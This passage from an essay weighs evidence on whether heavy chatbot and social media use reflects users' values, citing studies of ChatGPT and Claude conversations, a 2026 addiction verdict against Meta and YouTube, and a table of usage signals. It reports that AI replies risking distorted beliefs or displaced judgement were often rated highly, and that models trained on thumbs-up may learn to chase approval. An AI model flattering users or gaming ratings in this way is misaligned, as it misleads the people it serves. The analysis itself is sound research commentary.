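Heavy use is similarly ambiguous. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people by the end. The researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more because it helped. If so, a developer who cut them off could harm them, just as a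 ban would harm Clara.

The best evidence on ratings and later regret comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude. The team used software to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations, without reading them individually, by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace her judgement about what matters, or lead her to act against her values. Severe risks were rare, and even the most common, the risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

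In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found people who later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had written for them, and some said of the message that "it wasn't me". A preference model, which developers train to predict which replies people prefer, also sometimes gave the riskier reply a higher score, even though its developers had trained it to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

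The user knows more by the time she regrets a message, which is a reason to trust the regret, but some of what she has learned may be how the other person reacted. She may disown a message that said what she meant because it got a cold answer, or be satisfied with one that misrepresented her because the answer was warm. Her complaint that the message didn't sound like her is better evidence than disappointment with the result, because she could have made that complaint before sending it. Sharma and colleagues also accept that the high ratings may partly reflect a real wish to let someone else decide.

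### A jury considers addictive design

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury judged a case about heavy social media use. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whose lawyers called her Kaley, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. According to Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026), she claimed that constant notifications had made it nearly impossible to disengage. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that problematic use was real but different from clinical addiction.

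The jury found Meta and YouTube liable by ten votes to two and awarded Kaley $6 million. IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Guilty of Child Addiction* reports that the jurors decided infinite scroll, autoplay, beauty filters and algorithmic recommendations amounted to a "design defect" that made the platforms addictive. That finding is about the products, so it doesn't settle whether Kaley could have put her phone down on a particular evening, or how much of her behaviour was choice and how much was compulsion.

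The approach partly resembles Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which autoplay leaves a user fewer chances to stop and think. A company can restore those chances without working out who is like Ann and who is like Ben. With autoplay off, a contented viewer has to tap once for each video, and someone who has already had enough may leave. The case is stronger for children, because a nine-year-old's choice to join Instagram is poor evidence of her values by any of the tests.

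The verdict may not stand. A judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), but both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

### Which reading each signal favours

Suppose a platform's operators want to know whether Gwen's nightly session serves her values. Each kind of evidence they might collect tends to favour one answer.

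| Signal | Reading it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | She values it | Extra videos count as much as the ones she wanted |
| Ratings at the time | She values it | She gives them while she is enjoying the video and before any cost appears |
| Surveys afterwards | Often that it was an error | The enjoyment is over, and she may give the answer that sounds more respectable |
| Return visits | She values it | A habit brings her back just as a benefit would |
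| Limits she sets herself | Use above the limit was an error | She sets them in advance, when nothing is tempting her |

If Gwen set a limit, like the phone limits that Allcott and colleagues studied, it would show how much use she objects to. But she might be unhappy with her use even if she didn't set one.

The platform shouldn't give these signals equal weight. Suppose Gwen watches nine videos, likes most of them and comes back every night, but says in a survey afterwards that she would rather have stopped at five. The first three signals suggest that she values the extra videos, and the survey answer suggests that she doesn't. But a strong impulse could produce the first three, so together they may be little better evidence than one. Her survey answer has different weaknesses, so it should get more weight than any one of the others.

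A signal can also become less reliable once a company trains on it. If a platform ranks videos by the answers to its surveys, it will learn to show whatever makes people answer favourably, including videos that flatter them just before the survey. A thumbs-up on one of OpenAI's models was some evidence that a reply had helped, but it may have become less reliable once training rewarded the model for getting one. A company that wants to know whether its product benefits people should therefore keep at least one measure out of training. The limits users set on their own use are a good candidate, as long as the company doesn't make them harder to find.
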